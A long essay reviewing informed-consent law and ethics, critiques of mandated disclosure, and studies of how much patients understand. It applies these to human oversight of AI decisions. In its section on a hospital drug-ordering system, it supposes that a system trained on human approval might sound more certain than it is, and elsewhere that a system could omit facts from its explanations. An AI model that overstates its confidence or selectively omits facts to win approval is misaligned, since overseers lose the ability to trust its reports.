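*Understanding, interests and informed consent* (Bromwich, 2014) reconstructs Sreenivasan's argument. The obvious reason to require comprehension is that it lets participants protect their own interests. Those interests are already protected if independent reviewers have found that a trial's benefits to the participants outweigh its risks to them, without counting any benefit to science. Sreenivasan concludes that if a competent adult then hears an honest disclosure and volunteers, her consent is valid even if she is wrong about the balance of risks and benefits. On his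 account, the reviewers establish that the trial is a reasonable bet, and the volunteer only agrees to take part.

Bromwich replies that hardly any trials fit this description. Even a trial that compares two standard treatments usually adds blood tests, scans or biopsies that the patient's care does not require, and these carry risks without helping the patient. The few studies that add nothing risky, such as some that only record how patients fare under ordinary care, do not involve the misconception, because participants are right to think that their treatment is for their own good. This reply greatly reduces the number of trials to which Sreenivasan's argument applies but leaves his reasoning about those that remain mostly intact.

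Her other objection is more fundamental. Sreenivasan had suggested that, when reviewers have judged a trial favourable, agreeing to join without understanding it should be treated the same as refusing without understanding it. Bromwich argues that the two differ because consent gives permission. Someone who refuses a procedure without understanding it may lose a benefit, but leaving her alone doesn't violate her rights. If she agrees without knowing what she is permitting, whoever performs the procedure intrudes on her body without real permission, which wrongs her even if it does her good.

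Bromwich keeps Sreenivasan's idea that disclosure and understanding are separate requirements, and she and Millum work out what each should contain. They imagine a researcher who tells a volunteer about two risks of a drug and warns that there may be others. In the first case, those two are the only known risks. In the second, the researcher knows about a third and doesn't mention it. The volunteer understands the same facts in both cases, so his understanding cannot explain why his consent seems valid in the first and invalid in the second. They argue that the difference is that in the second case the researcher controls his decision by hiding a risk from him.

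They conclude that a researcher must disclose a fact if she knows it, has reason to think it is relevant to the volunteer's decision, and judges that he would reasonably expect to hear it. The volunteer has to understand much less. He must know that someone is asking for his consent, how to give or refuse it, and what he would be permitting. A patient who mishears a request for blood as a question about the traffic, and says yes, has not consented to give blood. But a patient can consent to an injection without understanding its risks, just as someone can lend a car without knowing what the borrower wants it for.

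Millum and Bromwich disagree with Sreenivasan about trials that are on balance bad for those who join. In the favourable trials he discusses, both sides would accept roughly the same small amount of understanding. Sreenivasan accepts it because reviewers have already protected the participants, so his argument does not support ignorant consent in unfavourable trials. Millum and Bromwich think the same minimum makes consent valid even there, because they derive it from what a person must understand to waive a right.

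Millum and Bromwich say that researchers need valid consent and also have a duty to help people decide well, which becomes stricter as the stakes rise. The duty has to be separate because, on their account, valid consent does not show that anyone has decided well. Without it, their account might seem to allow researchers to do terrible things to inattentive people. They discuss Billy, who has epilepsy and is about to join an early trial of a device that surgeons implant in the brain. The doctor explains everything, but Billy stares out of the window, skims the form and asks no questions. He knows that surgeons will open his skull, so his consent may well be valid, but Millum and Bromwich agree that it seems wrong to enrol him.

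Kaye (2020), in *Why 'understanding' of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research*, reaches a similar conclusion about trials in emergency childbirth and newborn care. He calls understanding neither necessary nor sufficient for valid consent. But he also says participants need to know that a trial is an experiment and may not help them, so in practice his position is less radical than his conclusion.

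Millum and Bromwich's minimum is low enough for most patients to meet, so consent that meets it is almost no evidence of whether the risks are worth taking. The third risk is just as dangerous in their first case, where the consent is valid, as in their second. An AI developer could even benefit from ignorance. If a company never tested its system for some danger, it would have nothing to disclose about it, and an overseer could validly approve the system's plan. Millum and Bromwich would say that the company had broken a different duty, like a researcher who stops reading the journals in her field.

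### How courts and regulators keep the questions apart

An English judge, Mr Justice Munby, once came close to treating a patient's informed wish as proof of what was good for him. Oliver Burke had a degenerative brain condition that would eventually leave him unable to swallow. He feared that doctors would then judge his life not worth living and stop feeding him through a tube. Munby declared that if Burke decided he wanted tube feeding, his decision established that it was in his best interests, at least until he was comatose and close to death.

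In *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors* (2005), the Court of Appeal set that declaration aside. The judges preferred to keep "best interests" for an objective test, because a patient's wishes and interests can conflict. For example, someone who urgently needs a blood transfusion may refuse it on religious grounds although he does not want to die. Doctors must respect the refusal, but that does not make it medically good for him. The right to refuse treatment also does not include a right to demand it. Doctors decide which treatments would benefit the patient overall, and the patient may accept or reject any of them, for irrational reasons or for none. If he wants a different treatment that the doctor thinks is inappropriate, she does not have to provide it, but she should offer to arrange a second opinion.

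The court also told Burke that he had nothing to fear. Doctors who have accepted a patient have a duty to take reasonable steps to keep him alive, and a doctor who deliberately ended the patient's life by stopping feeding against his wishes would have no defence to a murder charge. But that duty comes from the doctors' responsibility for his care, and his wish to live only "underscores" it.

In *JJ -v- Spectrum Community Health* (2023), the Court of Appeal applied *Burke* to JJ, a prisoner in Liverpool who wanted to eat boiled sweets. He could move little more than one finger, had no teeth, and ate lying flat on his back. After a speech therapist found a high risk that he would choke, his carers stopped giving him anything except soft food. Everyone agreed that he had the capacity to decide, and he said he understood and accepted the risk. He had also signed a refusal of resuscitation, so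 if he choked, the carer who had fed him the sweet might have had to watch him die.

JJ's lawyer argued that his informed choice would help protect the staff from prosecution, but the court disagreed. Care regulations require providers to treat people safely and contain no "consent defence" for care that the provider considers unacceptably risky. The trial judge had also thought a manslaughter prosecution possible despite JJ's consent. Lady Justice King wrote that patients may choose an option their doctors consider "positively ill advised," but only from among those on offer. JJ's sweets, unlike the postman's operation, were not on offer.

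A patient who agrees to an operation can still sue if the surgeon does it carelessly. For most research that the US government funds, a federal regulation called the Common Rule forbids consent forms that even appear to release researchers from liability for negligence. Under the same rule, an ethics committee must find a study's risks reasonable in relation to its expected benefits, including the knowledge it may produce, before researchers can enrol even willing volunteers.

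Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, apply the same reasoning to AI in hospitals. Some hospital software warns staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Patients and doctors usually cannot opt out of it, and telling patients about it does not lower the standard of accuracy it must meet. A patient can more easily refuse to talk to a mental-health chatbot before a therapy appointment. Even so, Spector-Bagdady and London think a hospital should have good evidence that the chatbot is safe, effective and fair before asking patients whether they want to use it. If a doctor has good reason to believe that a tool is faulty, a patient's agreement does not make it acceptable to use.

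### What an overseer can permit

People can waive only their own claims. A patient can let a surgeon operate on his own back but not on his neighbour's. Suppose an AI system that manages a city's ambulances proposes closing one of the depots. It predicts that the average response time will fall from nine minutes to eight, but that 5,000 people on the edge of the city will wait fourteen minutes instead of ten. If the system's human overseer, who lives in the centre, endorses the plan, she does not waive those 5,000 people's claim to an ambulance, because the claim belongs to them.

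She may still have authority to decide. Cities appoint officials to make choices like this, but an official's authority comes from the office, and finding an explanation convincing does not add to it. O'Neill makes a related point about public health, where individual consent cannot select a policy because everyone has to live under the same one. A water company, for example, cannot supply a different purity to each household. Vaccination is a mixed case, since British parents may refuse the measles vaccine for their children. Some did so at little risk while other people's vaccinated children protected theirs, but that protection weakened as more parents refused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a patient who needs an organ may demand the next one with full understanding and freedom, and still have no right to jump the queue.

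Whether the average response time will fall to eight minutes is a matter of fact. If the system has misread the traffic data, the response time will not fall, even if every resident understands and approves the plan. Much of what developers hope to learn from an overseer is also factual, such as whether a program contains a security hole or a new material will crack. A computer's owner can permit someone to run a program on it, but that permission does not make the program secure.

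A defender of endorsement can reply that many decisions are more like the singer's, which depended on how much her voice mattered to her. Spector-Bagdady and London accept that the right to decide is strongest when a choice is private and expresses a person's own values. For such choices, informed consent gives permission and is very good evidence that the decision is right.

The defender might add that even the postman chose correctly, because he may have cared about more than his job and wanted to get the whole business over with. That is possible, and a good doctor would ask him. But if every odd choice reveals a hidden value, no informed patient can ever make a mistake, and patients plainly do. Some later say they gave too much weight to a relative's story. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, no standard theory of what makes a life go well implies that a person's informed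 choice always improves it. Permission and correctness are therefore distinct even in private choices, where they are closely related.

When an AI system designs a house, the owner can decide where the kitchen goes, but her approval does not show that the beam above it will hold. These two kinds of question are not always easy to separate. If the system offers her a cheaper beam and describes it as adequate, she may think she is just choosing to save money when she is in fact accepting the system's judgement that the beam is strong enough.

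## Whether to abandon mandated disclosure or rebuild it as conversation

Consent establishes very little when a patient signs a form without reading it. Critics who think this is common disagree about the remedy. The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think lawmakers should mostly stop relying on mandated disclosure. Jay Katz, a physician who taught law, thought doctors and patients should talk to each other far more.

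### Why lawmakers keep adding disclosures that few people use

Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, criticise laws that require an expert or a business to give standard information to someone facing an unfamiliar choice. Such laws cover informed consent, loan terms, police warnings to suspects and the small print in contracts. They accept that information often helps people but deny that lawmakers can reliably improve decisions by requiring disclosure. Ben-Shahar (2014), in *More Than You Wanted to Know*, says more bluntly that disclosure "does not work, cannot be fixed, and can do more harm than good."

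The problems with mandated disclosure begin when lawmakers respond to stories like Rena Truman's. Her doctor repeatedly urged her to have a Pap smear but did not tell her what might happen if she refused, and she died of cervical cancer. In hindsight, one more sentence about a six-dollar test might have saved her, so a rule requiring that sentence looks obviously right. Such a rule also costs the government almost nothing and offends few people. The US Senate passed the Truth in Lending Act, which makes lenders disclose their terms, by 92 votes to none. Stories like Truman's only encourage more disclosure, because a patient harmed by a missing warning is easier to notice than one worn out by a long form. When a disclosure fails, lawmakers tend to conclude that it should have contained more.

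People don't read the disclosures they are given. A software site called PCpitstop once hid a promise of $1,000 in its licence agreement, and 3,000 people downloaded the software before anyone claimed the money. Simpler forms help less than one might expect, because replacing technical terms with plain language takes more words. One attempt to simplify the warning police give suspects put several rights into a single 32-word sentence.

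Even a short, clear form competes with all the others for a reader's time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider imagine a man called Chris who reads every disclosure he comes across in an ordinary day. They include 3,350 words of terms on one news site, an 800-word privacy policy on another and a 2,023-word privacy notice at the pharmacy. At 250 words a minute, those three alone would take him about 25 minutes. He also reads a two-page form about his flu shot, which does not seem to mention the one rumour that worried him. Any of these documents might be worth reading if it were the only one. But lawmakers consider disclosure rules one at a time, and few would oppose a new rule for banks because patients already have too many forms.

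A patient who reads and understands the whole disclosure still lacks the doctor's experience. Experts recognise patterns from many earlier cases and often cannot say what they noticed, so they cannot put it in a disclosure. Novices look for a shortcut. Schneider watched kidney patients who heard that one kind of dialysis meant two large needles in the arm three times a week and chose whatever the alternative was.

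Ben-Shahar and Schneider also cite evidence that people overestimate how unhappy a bad outcome will make them. This complicates the argument that the singer with the throat tumour knows best what her voice is worth. If she imagines life without it as worse than it would be, she sets *v* too low and may accept a higher risk of death than she should. She probably still knows more about what her voice is worth to her than her surgeon does, but her choice is weaker evidence of that worth than it first appeared.

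Mandated disclosure works only if every step succeeds. Suppose there are five steps: the law requires the right facts, the doctor supplies them, and the patient reads them, understands them and weighs them sensibly. If each step succeeds 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all five succeed only about a third of the time.

Disclosure can also do harm. American courts sometimes strike out an oppressive contract term because the seller hid it. A seller who has handed over a legally compliant form can reply that nothing was hidden, even if the customer never read it.

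Ben-Shahar and Schneider offer no single replacement for mandated disclosure. They observe that people facing hard choices usually look for advice rather than data, and they suggest building on that with ratings, sensible defaults and, for choices that too often end in disaster, outright bans. In *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (2015) they add that policymakers will sometimes have to work out which problems need real regulation and what kind would help. They admit that relying on advice has a weakness too, because it is hard to ensure that an adviser is competent and on the client's side.

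### What disclosure does to the people who must make it

Disclosure might still protect people who never read it. According to one economic argument, a few careful customers refuse bad terms, and a seller who cannot tell them from careless ones has to offer everyone better terms. Ben-Shahar and Schneider reply that sellers often can tell. The cable company Comcast let customers opt out of compulsory arbitration if they wrote in within 30 days, so only those who studied the small print benefited. A surgeon can tell even more easily which patients ask questions before signing.

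Eric Orts, a professor of legal studies and business ethics, makes a stronger defence in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. A company that must report its greenhouse gas emissions has to measure them first, and may decide to cut them. Financial reports also give courts and regulators something to check when a company lies. Orts argues that Ben-Shahar and Schneider leave out such successes and confuse legally required disclosures with contract terms that companies write to protect themselves.

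Ben-Shahar and Schneider concede part of this. When Los Angeles made restaurants display hygiene grades in their windows, the restaurants became cleaner. But they also cite a study which found that publishing hospital ratings made doctors and hospitals reluctant to treat the sickest patients. Disclosure can evidently change what experts do, for better or worse, depending on what they must disclose.

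This probably happens in clinics at least sometimes. A surgeon who has to say "one in a hundred ends in paralysis" aloud may think harder about whether the operation is worth it. But judging by the early studies that Hall cites, there is little evidence for such an effect.

### Patients who would rather not decide

In *The Life of the Sick Person*, an excerpt from his book *The Practice of Autonomy*, Schneider (1998) had earlier attacked the assumption that patients want to make their own medical decisions. The assumption rests on the reasoning that people want to control the decisions that shape their lives, and that few decisions matter more than medical ones. Schneider thinks this describes healthy people better than sick ones.

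His evidence comes largely from patients' memoirs. The choreographer Agnes de Mille found after a stroke that every small movement took all her attention, and she resisted even her doctors' attempts to explain things. Other patients feared the blame if they chose badly, and some were just bored. The writer Wilfrid Sheed wanted his doctors to tell him what to do and then talk about the World Series. One patient signed everything unread and tried not to listen, because "All I wanted to know was, would it hurt?"

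Some of this comes from fear rather than ignorance. A doctor with cancer could easily have read his own chest X-rays on the way back to the clinic, but he never looked at them because he was terrified of what he might see.

People who publish memoirs about their illnesses are hardly typical patients, so these cases show that the reluctance exists, but not how common it is. Ben-Shahar and Schneider cite one survey in which patients averaged 80 out of 100 for wanting information and only 33 for wanting to decide. The law already lets a patient decline to hear the details. Schneider criticizes bioethicists for increasingly treating deciding as a duty, which *After Autonomy* (2006) calls "mandatory autonomy."

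### Katz's case for conversation

Katz thought judges had never seriously tried informed consent. In *Legal and Ethical Issues of Consent in Healthcare*, an encyclopedia article, he called the doctrine a slogan that judges had been "too timid or too wise to translate into law." They had focused on whether doctors listed the risks and had set no rules for examining the quality of the patient's consent. Katz found this understandable, since the patients who sued were those injured by a risk. But a doctor can list every risk and still steer the patient toward a decision the doctor has already made.

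He also thought judges had misunderstood the profession. They treated a doctor's silence as a careless oversight, but Hippocrates had told doctors to conceal most things from their patients, and many doctors still regarded silence as good medicine.

Katz (1984) set out his alternative in *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient*. *Professor Katz's Study of Human Relationships* (Hashimoto and Haddad, 1988) explains that he separated a person's right to decide from the psychological capacity to reflect and choose, which conversation can improve. A patient who tells the doctor to take over may mean it, or may have slipped back into a frightened child's trust in a parent. Katz would therefore require doctors to discuss the illness and the options even with patients who want to hand over the decision, which he admitted was somewhat coercive.

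Doctors would have to talk about uncertainty too. Medical knowledge is incomplete, no doctor has mastered all of it, and a doctor cannot always tell whether a doubt reflects the limits of the field or their own. Katz observed that doctors discuss such doubts freely with colleagues but suppress them, mostly without noticing, when they talk to patients. This makes treatment look more certain to work than it is, and so favours unnecessary surgery. Katz suspected that when doctors say patients cannot bear uncertainty, they are projecting their own discomfort onto them.

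Schneider and Katz thus disagree about a patient like de Mille. Schneider would let her leave the decision to her doctors, while Katz would have them talk to her first and let her hand it over only if she still wanted to. Katz's psychoanalytic explanation is hard to test, and it doesn't fit the doctor who avoided his own X-rays very well, since he knew exactly what he was avoiding. But finding out whether a patient has a view is worth one conversation, and a patient too exhausted to talk one day may be able to a few days later.

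The more serious objection is time. If a doctor sees 20 patients a day and spends an extra 15 minutes with each, that adds five hours. Metapsychology's review of Katz's *The Silent World of Doctor and Patient* points out that American insurers' cost-cutting already pushes doctors to spend less time with patients. Katz answered briefly that more conversation might lower medical costs, presumably because some patients would turn down treatment they did not need. *After Autonomy* asks, "In what world could all this happen?" after listing similar proposals for doctors to tailor consent to each patient within a long, trusting relationship.

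### Support from other people and from language models

A language model can talk with a patient for longer than doctors have time to. Allen, Levy and Wilkinson (2025), in *Empowering Patient Autonomy*, propose using one in the consent process. They start from Wilkinson and Levy's earlier account of autonomy, which holds that people decide well because of outside support, or "scaffolding." Someone buying a house consults websites, relatives and a lawyer, and people still consider the choice their own. By contrast, a patient may get only one conversation with a surgeon.

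Under their proposal, the doctor first discusses the patient's goals. The patient then goes home and questions a clinically validated language model for as long as he likes, including about things too trivial to bother a doctor with. The model writes a report for the doctor on what the patient asked and what he seems to have misunderstood. Finally, the doctor discusses those points with the patient and confirms his consent.

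The model would also help patients make vague values precise. A man who says he cares about "quality of life" may need several questions before he knows whether he would accept two years of fatigue for a better chance of living to 80. Allen and colleagues see a danger here, because the choice and order of questions can influence his answer. Patients might also click through the conversation without reading it, or defer to the model as an authority. A model could also favour treatments that make money for its owner.

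Steering would be hard to detect. If patients who used the model chose surgery less often than others, the model might have pushed them away from it or helped them see that they did not want it. Allen and colleagues suggest checking whether patients stick to their choices and can explain them in terms of their own priorities. These checks would catch clumsy manipulation, but a skilled manipulator could pass both. Allen and colleagues also argue that researchers can audit a model's wording across thousands of conversations, which nobody can do with a surgeon's.

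No clinical trial supports the proposal, but it answers some of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's objections. A model can explain a form at any reading level, and could read all of Chris's documents and show him which one matters. That would turn disclosure into advice, which Ben-Shahar and Schneider think people want. The proposal would help de Mille much less, because de Mille did not want another conversation with anyone.

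It also depends on the doctor, who knows more medicine than the patient and can catch the model's mistakes. Under endorsement after explanation, the AI system both makes and explains the recommendation, and the overseer may have nobody more expert to turn to. A separate system could advise her, but she would have to judge that system too.

### Consent as a compliance ritual

Menon and colleagues use the history of informed consent to advise developers and regulators on how AI systems should explain themselves. They draw five lessons:

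1. Explaining a decision to people respects their dignity, even if they have few alternatives.
2. A good explanation is selective, with more detail where the risk is higher.
3. Professional norms matter as well as rules.
4. Ideas of a good explanation change, so regulators should schedule revisions. The first American rules on consent to research stayed in force for forty years.
5. Explanations affect trust in the whole field, so developers should give them routinely and not only after something has gone wrong.

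The first lesson suits someone whom an AI system has turned down for a job. It is less relevant to an overseer checking whether a program is secure, who needs the explanation to be accurate more than respectful. The second lesson is risky for the overseer, because the system whose action she is judging would choose what to leave out.

The third lesson comes with a warning that a doctor can satisfy a disclosure rule by collecting a signature, even if the patient hasn't read the form. Every member of the research team had signed a multi-page form at the dentist without reading it, and hospitals may write such forms mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Menon and colleagues expect rules for AI explanations to have the same problem. They describe an experiment in which researchers drafted such rules alongside the systems the rules would govern, and found it easy to write poor explanations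 that complied.

In medicine, norms make up for some of this. Senior doctors correct trainees who explain things badly, and a doctor who treats patients with contempt may lose colleagues' respect. Medicine has mostly relied on informal checks like these to make sure patients understand. Software developers have no comparable tradition, so Menon and colleagues want outside bodies to demand evidence that users understand the explanations.

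They nonetheless think that a duty to explain could do some good before anyone reads an explanation. A developer choosing between two equally good designs might pick the one that is easier to explain. This is Orts's argument applied to software, and it is probably the best reason to keep requiring explanations that overseers mostly ignore.

### What each side would expect from an AI rule

Suppose the law required AI systems to explain every significant action and get a person's agreement first. A system that manages a hospital's drug orders might ask a pharmacist to approve 200 orders a day, each with a 500-word explanation. Reading the explanations would take her nearly seven hours a day.

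On Ben-Shahar and Schneider's account, she will soon approve orders without reading the explanations. After the first fatal mistake, lawmakers will require another 100 words about drug interactions, which would add 80 minutes of reading to her day. The developer will cite her approval in its defence, and lawmakers who think they have dealt with the problem will be slower to require tests of the system itself. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would prefer to ban the most dangerous orders outright, or to give her a short recommendation from an adviser she has reason to trust.

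Katz would regard most of the pharmacist's approvals as submission. He would also expect the system's explanations to sound more certain than they should. Doctors overstate their certainty to avoid facing their own doubts, while a system trained on human approval might do so because people reward confidence. He would have the pharmacist and the system discuss perhaps five difficult orders a day, for 20 minutes each. The system would flag its uncertainties, and the pharmacist would say what she had not followed. The other 195 orders would need a different safeguard.

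Allen and colleagues' account suggests she would do better with independent help. Menon and colleagues would expect the developer to do the minimum unless a regulator tested whether she understood.

The pharmacist has advantages over a patient because she is not ill or frightened, and checking orders is her job. Ben-Shahar and Schneider accept that people who make the same decision regularly become good at it. But practice teaches her little unless she finds out which of her approvals were mistakes. The hospital could slip in some orders it knows to be wrong and tell her afterwards which ones she approved. If she caught many more of them after a 20-minute discussion than after a quick read, that would support Katz. If she caught no more, the hospital would have good reason to use her time for something else.

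## How much patients understand after disclosure, and what improves it

Since about 1980, researchers have tested patients' understanding by asking people who have already consented to a trial or treatment what they agreed to. Most of this work concerns clinical trials, and much less concerns ordinary treatment. It makes sense to consider the two separately because people who join a trial have more to understand, including that the treatment is part of an experiment and that chance may decide who gets it.

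### What people in clinical trials know

*Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies covering 135 groups of participants. About three-quarters of participants knew they could withdraw at any time (75.8 per cent) and that taking part was voluntary (74.7 per cent). Only about half understood randomisation, in which chance decides who gets which treatment (52.1 per cent), or the use of a placebo, a dummy treatment (53.3 per cent). These figures are rough because the studies varied a lot, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between understanding of withdrawal (95 per cent confidence interval 70.6 to 80.3) and of randomisation (41.3 to 62.7).

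Two-thirds of participants understood the risks and side effects, but only 54.9 per cent could name one. The two figures come from partly different studies, but the gap probably also reflects how researchers asked, because someone can correctly agree that a drug has side effects without knowing what any of them are.

The right to withdraw resembles something people already know, since they leave jobs and evening classes. Randomisation contradicts what they know about doctors, who are supposed to choose a treatment because it suits the patient. According to *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, participants often have a basic grasp of it through comparisons such as drawing names from a hat, but few fully understand what it is for. (If doctors chose who got the new drug, they might give it to the sickest patients, and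 the drug would look worse than it is.)

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) updated the 2015 review with research published up to April 2023, bringing the total to 117 studies and 22,118 participants. The table compares some of the results, as percentages of participants who understood each point.

| What participants understood | 2015 review | 2024 update, overall | 2024 update, lowest and highest group of countries |
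|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | 66.2 | 97.5 | 50.7 to 88.8 |
| Taking part is voluntary | 74.7 | 67.3 | 71.0 to 79.8 |
| At least one risk, by name | 54.9 | 43.4 | 57.7 to 69.4 |
| Randomisation | 52.1 | 39.4 | 51.9 to 65.7 |
| Placebo | 53.3 | 4.8 | 24.9 to 64.0 |

The last column shows a problem with the update. Wu and colleagues also sorted the studies into least developed, developing and developed countries. Each overall figure should fall between the lowest and highest figures for these groups, but none of the five does.

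The weighting may explain why the figure for placebos is so low. Pooling usually gives more weight to studies with more precise results, and a result close to 0 or 100 per cent looks very precise. Suppose two studies of 100 people each find that 2 per cent and 50 per cent understand placebos. The simple average is 26 per cent, but weighting the studies by their apparent precision gives about 5.5 per cent. The finding that only one participant in twenty understands placebos therefore deserves little trust, and the 2015 figures, though older, are safer to rely on.

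Tam and colleagues found no significant improvement in any component over 30 years. They suggest that understanding may have reached a ceiling, trials may have become more complicated, researchers may not have tried hard enough, or their own analysis may have been too weak to detect a change. They found that participants with less education were less likely to understand randomisation and placebo. Critically ill participants were less likely to understand the nature of the study or be able to name a risk.

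Averages also hide large differences between trials. In *The reality of informed consent*, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska (2021) reviewed 14 studies that tested participants with questionnaires. Correct answers on randomisation ranged from 10 per cent among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96 per cent in one group of Americans considering an HIV vaccine trial. At least half of the participants understood randomisation in five of the eight studies for which they list a figure, so their conclusion that only a small minority understood it is too pessimistic.

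People do not always understand that they may refuse to take part or leave. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85 per cent of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21 per cent of rural ones. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* reports that only 27 per cent of participants in a malnutrition survey in western Ethiopia knew that they could withdraw, and about as many knew that the survey was research. This was not a clinical trial, and people in an area of armed conflict may have mistaken researchers asking about food for aid workers bringing it.

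At the other extreme, *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences* found that every participant in a trial on diabetes in pregnancy understood randomisation, while 83 per cent understood their right to withdraw. Most people can evidently understand randomisation, though one trial does not show how to explain it in every setting.

### Mistaking research for care

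A participant can know many facts about a trial and still misunderstand how it differs from ordinary treatment. Suppose a woman with arthritis joins a trial that compares a new drug with a placebo. Her own doctor would choose a drug for her and raise the dose if her pain got worse. In the trial, a computer assigns her to a group, the trial's written plan fixes the dose, and the doctor she sees may not know whether she is taking the drug. Researchers accept these restrictions to learn something that will help future patients. If she believes that the doctor chose these arrangements for her benefit, she has the therapeutic misconception.

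This can make her consent misleading even if she can recite the risks. She may reason that the doctor wouldn't have offered her the trial if it weren't good for her, and so give the risks less thought.

Patients who know that a trial is research can still misunderstand its benefits and risks. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska describe a study of 50 American cancer patients, all of whom knew they were in a research study and recognised its purpose. Only 20 per cent understood that the benefits were uncertain and that taking part carried additional risks. More than 30 per cent did not know that other treatments were available.

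Researchers define the misconception differently, so it is hard to tell how common it is. Tam and colleagues defined it as not realising that success was uncertain, and found that 62.4 per cent of participants did not have it, with an interval from 50.1 to 73.2. Wu and colleagues define it more broadly as "research participants not appreciating important differences between research and treatment," although they then select studies using the narrower definition. The woman with arthritis might know that the drug could fail and still think her doctor had picked it for her. The share of participants free of the misconception in the broader sense is therefore probably below 62 per cent.

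Phase I trials, which test a drug's safety and dose in a small number of people, show that participants can understand the risks and still have the misconception. In the 2015 review, participants in these trials were more likely than others to understand the risks and their right to withdraw, but also more likely to have the misconception. Many phase I participants have cancer and no other treatment left to try, so they have a strong reason to hope. This last difference is uncertain, however, because the 2024 update found that slightly more participants were free of the misconception in phase I than in later phases, 63.5 per cent against 58.1 per cent.

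### What ordinary patients expect from treatment

Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that patients in ordinary care understand no more than trial participants, because researchers probably explain things more thoroughly than busy doctors do. Studies of two common treatments give this inference some support.

One is angioplasty, in which a cardiologist opens a narrowed artery in the heart, usually leaving a small mesh tube called a stent to keep it open. It improves outcomes for people having a heart attack. For people with stable heart disease, it can relieve chest pain, but trials have found it prevents no more deaths or heart attacks than drugs alone.

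Rothberg and colleagues (2010), in *Patients' and cardiologists' perceptions of the benefits of percutaneous coronary intervention*, surveyed 153 patients at one American hospital who had agreed to have their arteries examined and to undergo angioplasty if it seemed necessary, and found that 88 per cent of them believed angioplasty would reduce their risk of a heart attack. NEJM's *Patients Still Overestimate Benefits of Elective PCI* (2010) adds that 82 per cent expected it to reduce their risk of a fatal heart attack. Almost three-quarters thought that without it they would probably have a heart attack within five years.

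A patient who hears that a doctor can open his partly blocked artery will naturally assume that the blockage was about to kill him. If he consents for that reason, he accepts the risks of the procedure for a benefit it does not provide.

The survey also covered 27 cardiologists, and their answers suggest that doctors were part of the problem. Given invented cases, 63 per cent thought the benefits were limited to relieving symptoms, so a sizeable minority apparently expected more. Among those who saw no benefit in two of the cases, 43 per cent would have gone ahead anyway. Doctors were also more likely than their own patients to report that the patient had had chest pain before the procedure, so some may have been treating symptoms that the patient did not think he had.

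The study was small, and Rothberg and colleagues knew little about what the doctors had told the patients beforehand. *Refining a brief decision aid in stable CAD* cites a larger study with a similar result, in which Whittle and colleagues interviewed 1,650 patients and their doctors. Of the patients, 83 per cent expected to live longer as well as feel better, although their cardiologists did not expect them to live longer.

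The other treatment is chemotherapy for cancer that has spread. In lung and bowel cancer at this stage, it can add weeks or months of life and ease symptoms, but it does not cure. Weeks, Catalano and colleagues (2012), in *Patients' Expectations about Effects of Chemotherapy for Advanced Cancer*, studied 1,193 Americans who had chosen chemotherapy. Four to seven months after diagnosis, interviewers asked them how likely they had thought a cure was after talking with their doctors. The correct answer was "not at all likely," but 69 per cent of patients with lung cancer and 81 per cent of those with bowel cancer gave a different answer.

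"Some other answer" included "a little likely," "don't know" and refusing to reply. When Weeks and colleagues stopped counting "don't know" and refusals as errors, the factors associated with error stayed much the same. Patients' education made no significant difference in the main analysis, but it did when only "very likely" counted as wrong. The odds of giving that answer were about half as high for patients with a college degree as for those who had not finished high school, so education may protect people only from the most serious error.

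Little of the high rate of inaccurate answers can be explained by the sample leaving out patients who refused chemotherapy, perhaps because they knew it could not cure them. Of the 1,274 patients who had discussed chemotherapy with a doctor, only 81 refused it. About 74 per cent of those who accepted gave an inaccurate answer. Even if all 81 had known that a cure was impossible, the figure for the whole group would still be about 69 per cent.

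The fact these patients missed, whether treatment offers any chance of cure, can decide whether a patient accepts it. Weeks and colleagues cite earlier research in which patients with advanced cancer said they would accept toxic treatment for a 1 per cent chance of cure, but not for a substantial increase in life expectancy with no chance of cure.

Nobody recorded what the doctors told these patients. The doctors may have avoided the subject, or they may have said clearly that a cure was impossible and the patients did not take it in. In the second case, the D.C. Circuit was far too confident that nearly everyone can follow a plain explanation. Some patients may also have understood but given an interviewer a more hopeful answer.

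With both treatments, patients thought the proposed treatment was better than it was. This is worse for informed consent than random confusion. If some patients expected too much and others too little, some would wrongly accept and others would wrongly refuse, and doctors might notice the refusals. When nearly everyone expects too much, patients readily agree and doctors see no sign of a problem.

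### Feeling informed

Patients' ratings of their own understanding, which a doctor can get with a single question, are an imperfect substitute for a test. *Understanding Informed Consent* (Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 275 Romanian adults, who read about an imaginary diagnostic procedure online, answered eight multiple-choice questions about it and rated how well they understood it. On average they got 6.81 questions right and rated their understanding 4.22 out of 5. People who gave themselves higher ratings tended to score higher, but with many exceptions (the correlation was 0.35).

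These data do not really support Tănase and colleagues' interpretation that patients often overestimate their understanding. Participants rated themselves highly and also scored highly, and there is no obvious way to decide whether a rating of 4.22 out of 5 is too confident for someone who gets 85 per cent of the questions right. The sample is also far from typical of patients. Participants came through Facebook, WhatsApp and personal e-mail lists, their average age was 32, and about 70 per cent had a degree. None of them faced the procedure, so none had reason to fear it or hope to benefit from it.

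Of the participants, 56 per cent would have signed the consent form, 38 per cent said it depended on the situation, and the rest would have refused. Comprehension scores did not differ significantly between the three groups. So, at least in this imaginary case, a researcher could infer almost nothing from a person's willingness to sign about whether they had understood.

Better evidence of overconfidence comes from the Argentine trial participants whom Pietrzykowski and Smilowska mention. Of these participants, 51.4 per cent rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3 per cent scored high on a test. Since 83.5 per cent recalled reading the whole consent form, reading it was evidently not enough for most of them to understand the trial well.

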